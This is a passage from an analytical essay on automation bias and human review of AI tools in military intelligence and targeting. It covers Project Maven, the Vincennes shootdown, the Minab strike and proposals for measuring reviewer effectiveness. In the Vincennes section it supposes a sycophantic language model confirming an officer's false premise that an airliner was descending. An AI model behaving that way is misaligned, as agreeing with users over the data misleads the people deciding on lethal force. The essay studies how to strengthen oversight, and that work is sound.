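Purpose-built systems can have high error rates in service. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Project Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, and Maven may have improved. But an officer who asks a chatbot about ships' manifests has no similar figure unless somebody has tested it on that task. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warned in *Not Oracles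 of the Battlefield* that without clear limits, users would push all-purpose military assistants into tasks that nobody had tested.

The polished format is the part of the chain most clearly specific to language models. Writing a standard intelligence report used to take an analyst some work, so the format was a sign that a person had gone through the sources. A language model can produce the same format in seconds from an unchecked claim. A classifier would have given the analyst a number and a line of the manifest. The analyst would still have had to write the report, and writing "the ship is carrying nuclear components" might have led them to ask how anyone knew.

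The missing check was an organisational failure. CNN found that different parts of the military use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. Requiring someone else to read the original manifest before aircraft take off would have helped with either a purpose-built system or a general language model.

A classifier would therefore probably have prevented this incident, mainly because nobody could have mistaken its output for finished intelligence. But it would also have missed a real shipment that showed up only when someone read the manifest and the intercepts together.

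### Experiments on following bad advice

Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, often with simulated aircraft. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor a set of instruments, some with a computer aid and some without. The instruments were always right, and the students knew that the aid could be wrong. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97 per cent for students working alone. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, about two-thirds of the students followed it.

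In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants first answered on their own. Some then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's self-confidence, and whether the aid was described as highly competent also made a difference.

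Many of the three million people the Pentagon has given chatbots are probably in the middle group, with enough experience to find the tools useful but not enough to know where they fail. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft. Trained officers might be more careful, but training can also make the problem worse, as it did for the Patriot crews who had learned to trust their system.

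Newer studies test how people respond to advice from language models. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports on two of them. In one, Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles over three experiments. Many could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it was right. In the first experiment, access to a correct chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points, and access to a wrong one lowered it by 15. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the effect, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender".

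On those figures, relying on the chatbot is sensible for most purposes. If it is right with probability *p*, accuracy changes by 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) points on average, which is a gain whenever *p* is above 0.375. But that average counts every puzzle equally, and an analyst who gains a little on hundreds of routine questions can still do great harm by accepting one wrong answer about a Chinese ship.

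In the second study, by Batista and Griffiths at Princeton, people tried to work out the hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. A chatbot's ordinary behaviour had much the same effect as showing people only examples that fitted their first guess, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". Intelligence analysts are often in a similar position. An analyst who suspects that a cargo is nuclear and asks a chatbot for supporting evidence may become more certain without learning anything that distinguishes a nuclear shipment from an ordinary one. Defense One also quotes a warning that experienced analysts could be discouraged from using their "gut feeling", the kind of feeling Petrov relied on, which can pick out rare exceptions.

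None of these experiments tested intelligence officers on realistic files. They are good evidence that a person who nominally reviews a machine's advice may add little protection, but they don't show how often a military analyst would miss a particular error.

### Correct data on the USS *Vincennes*

Human review can also introduce an error that the machine did not make. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), the ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code.

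Officers had received warnings about F-14s at the airport the airliner took off from, and an operator had linked the airliner to a military code that probably came from another aircraft on the ground. The crew then interpreted what followed as an attack. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft. Fogarty's investigators concluded that stress and expectations had probably distorted how the crew read the data.

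Aegis was a purpose-built system with accurate data, so accuracy alone doesn't make a system safe. Its design may have contributed to the error, because the large displays in the command centre didn't show altitude. Operators had to read it from small screens and compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Another possible but unproven cause is that the computers had reassigned the airliner's first track number to a distant American aircraft that really was descending. A crew member who asked for the old number would then have received accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

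A system that reported "climbing, civilian code" in plain words might have saved the airliner. This is an argument for clear output, which a language model or a few lines of ordinary software could provide. But a language model might also have made things worse. If an officer had asked why the F-14 was descending, a model that tends to agree with its users might have explained the descent instead of pointing out that the plane was climbing.

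### Time to check

Two days before CNN's report, witnesses concerned about speed told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). According to Just Security, an American law and policy site, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, ten times as many as it could process before Maven.

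At a thousand targets a day, one team working around the clock would have only 86 seconds for each, while 20 teams would have almost half an hour. Judging whether review was adequate therefore also requires knowing how many reviewers there were and what they had to check. ARI, an American advocacy group, points out that a system could meet the Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" even if an operator had only scanned the recommendation.

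A purpose-built system usually leaves less to check than a language model. If it flags one line of a manifest, an officer might need three minutes to look up the goods. A language model's report could contain 20 claims, which would take an hour to check at the same rate. Separating the two or three claims that justify the action from the background would speed this up. Linking each claim to its source would also help, though reviewers would still have to open the links.

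### Evidence from somewhere else

The strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed more than 170 people, most of them children, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Accounts of the cause differ. The senators' letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes former officials and others who blame human analysts for missing public information about the school and changes in satellite images. Both could be right if people failed to update a database that the software then used.

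The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst had left a note identifying the building as a school, but that the relevant systems weren't connected. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whom Völkerrechtsblog cites, points out that journalists identified the school from public sources alone. A reviewer could have found the mistake by searching for the building elsewhere, but not by looking only at the target list.

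A bipartisan House bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is fairly easy for missile warning, because radar and satellites detect the same missile in different ways. It is harder when a language model has already read the manifest, the news and the intercepts, because the reviewer may have no source left that did not influence the model's answer. The reviewer can still check whether the model read the original documents correctly, but this does not show whether the documents are true.

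A "non-AI source" can also be wrong, and the outdated record in Minab may have been entirely human work. A general model could itself be the independent check, for instance by searching for a school's website at the address of every proposed target. Semafor makes a version of this argument when it says that AI would have been unlikely to make the analysts' error. If the model could stop a strike but not start one, a hallucination would delay a strike rather than kill children.

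### Authority to refuse

A reviewer who finds a problem also has to be able to stop the operation. In 1988 the captain of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, judged that the airliner was not a threat, but the decision to fire belonged to the captain of the *Vincennes*. Just Security mentions reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, although the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation. In the Chinese ship case, by contrast, somebody who had doubts also had the power to call off the boarding.

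No software can give officers the authority to reject a machine's recommendation, and neither purpose-built systems nor language models have a natural advantage here. Procedures can undermine that authority without removing it. If an officer has to write a page to reject a recommendation but can accept it with one click, tired officers will accept more of them. Requiring a short reason for either choice would remove that incentive but would take some time.

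### Confidence that means something

Reviewers can't check everything equally carefully, so they need to know which outputs are most likely to be wrong. A purpose-built classifier has an advantage here if its builders have checked its calibration on thousands of similar cases. A language model may be well calibrated on common questions but not on a rare one about nuclear cargo.

The confidence figure also has to reach the person who decides. If the chatbot had given its identification of the cargo a 55 per cent chance of being right, that figure could still have been left out when AI rewrote the finding as a standard report. The analyst's software could prevent this by keeping the original figure and sources in every later version.

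People can become less careful with a tool even when it really is reliable. In an invented example, one tool makes 10 errors in 100 reports, and its wary users catch 9 of them, leaving 1. A second tool makes only 4 errors in 100 reports, but its users have come to expect it to be right and catch only 2, leaving 2. Testing the tools without their users would favour the second, although more of its errors go uncaught. This shows why Probasco and colleagues want commanders to consider the person and the machine as one system.

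### Measuring what reviewers catch

The armed forces could collect the most useful data themselves. For every AI-supported report, they could record whether the reviewer opened the original sources, how long the review took, what changed and whether the report later proved correct. They would also need to review a random sample of approved reports thoroughly a second time, because errors that everyone had overlooked would otherwise be missing from the records.

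They could also plant errors to test whether analysts notice them, as airport security agencies do by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray screening. Doing this with live military intelligence would be reckless, since simulated data on a live system caused the false alarm of November 1979. Exercises on a separate network could use realistic shipping files instead. Analysts would work without AI, with a cargo classifier, with a general language model, or with a language model linked to the classifier and the original documents. Half of each group's reports would arrive in the standard format and half as rough notes, to show how much a polished format affects whether analysts catch the errors.

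If reviewers caught 60 per cent of the errors from one system and 40 per cent from another, about 100 planted errors for each system would usually be enough to detect the difference. The errors would have to be rare, because people look harder when they expect to find them. At one error in every 50 reports, the test would need 5,000 reports for each system, so it would probably have to be part of routine training over many months.

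Researchers should also count correct reports that reviewers wrongly rejected.
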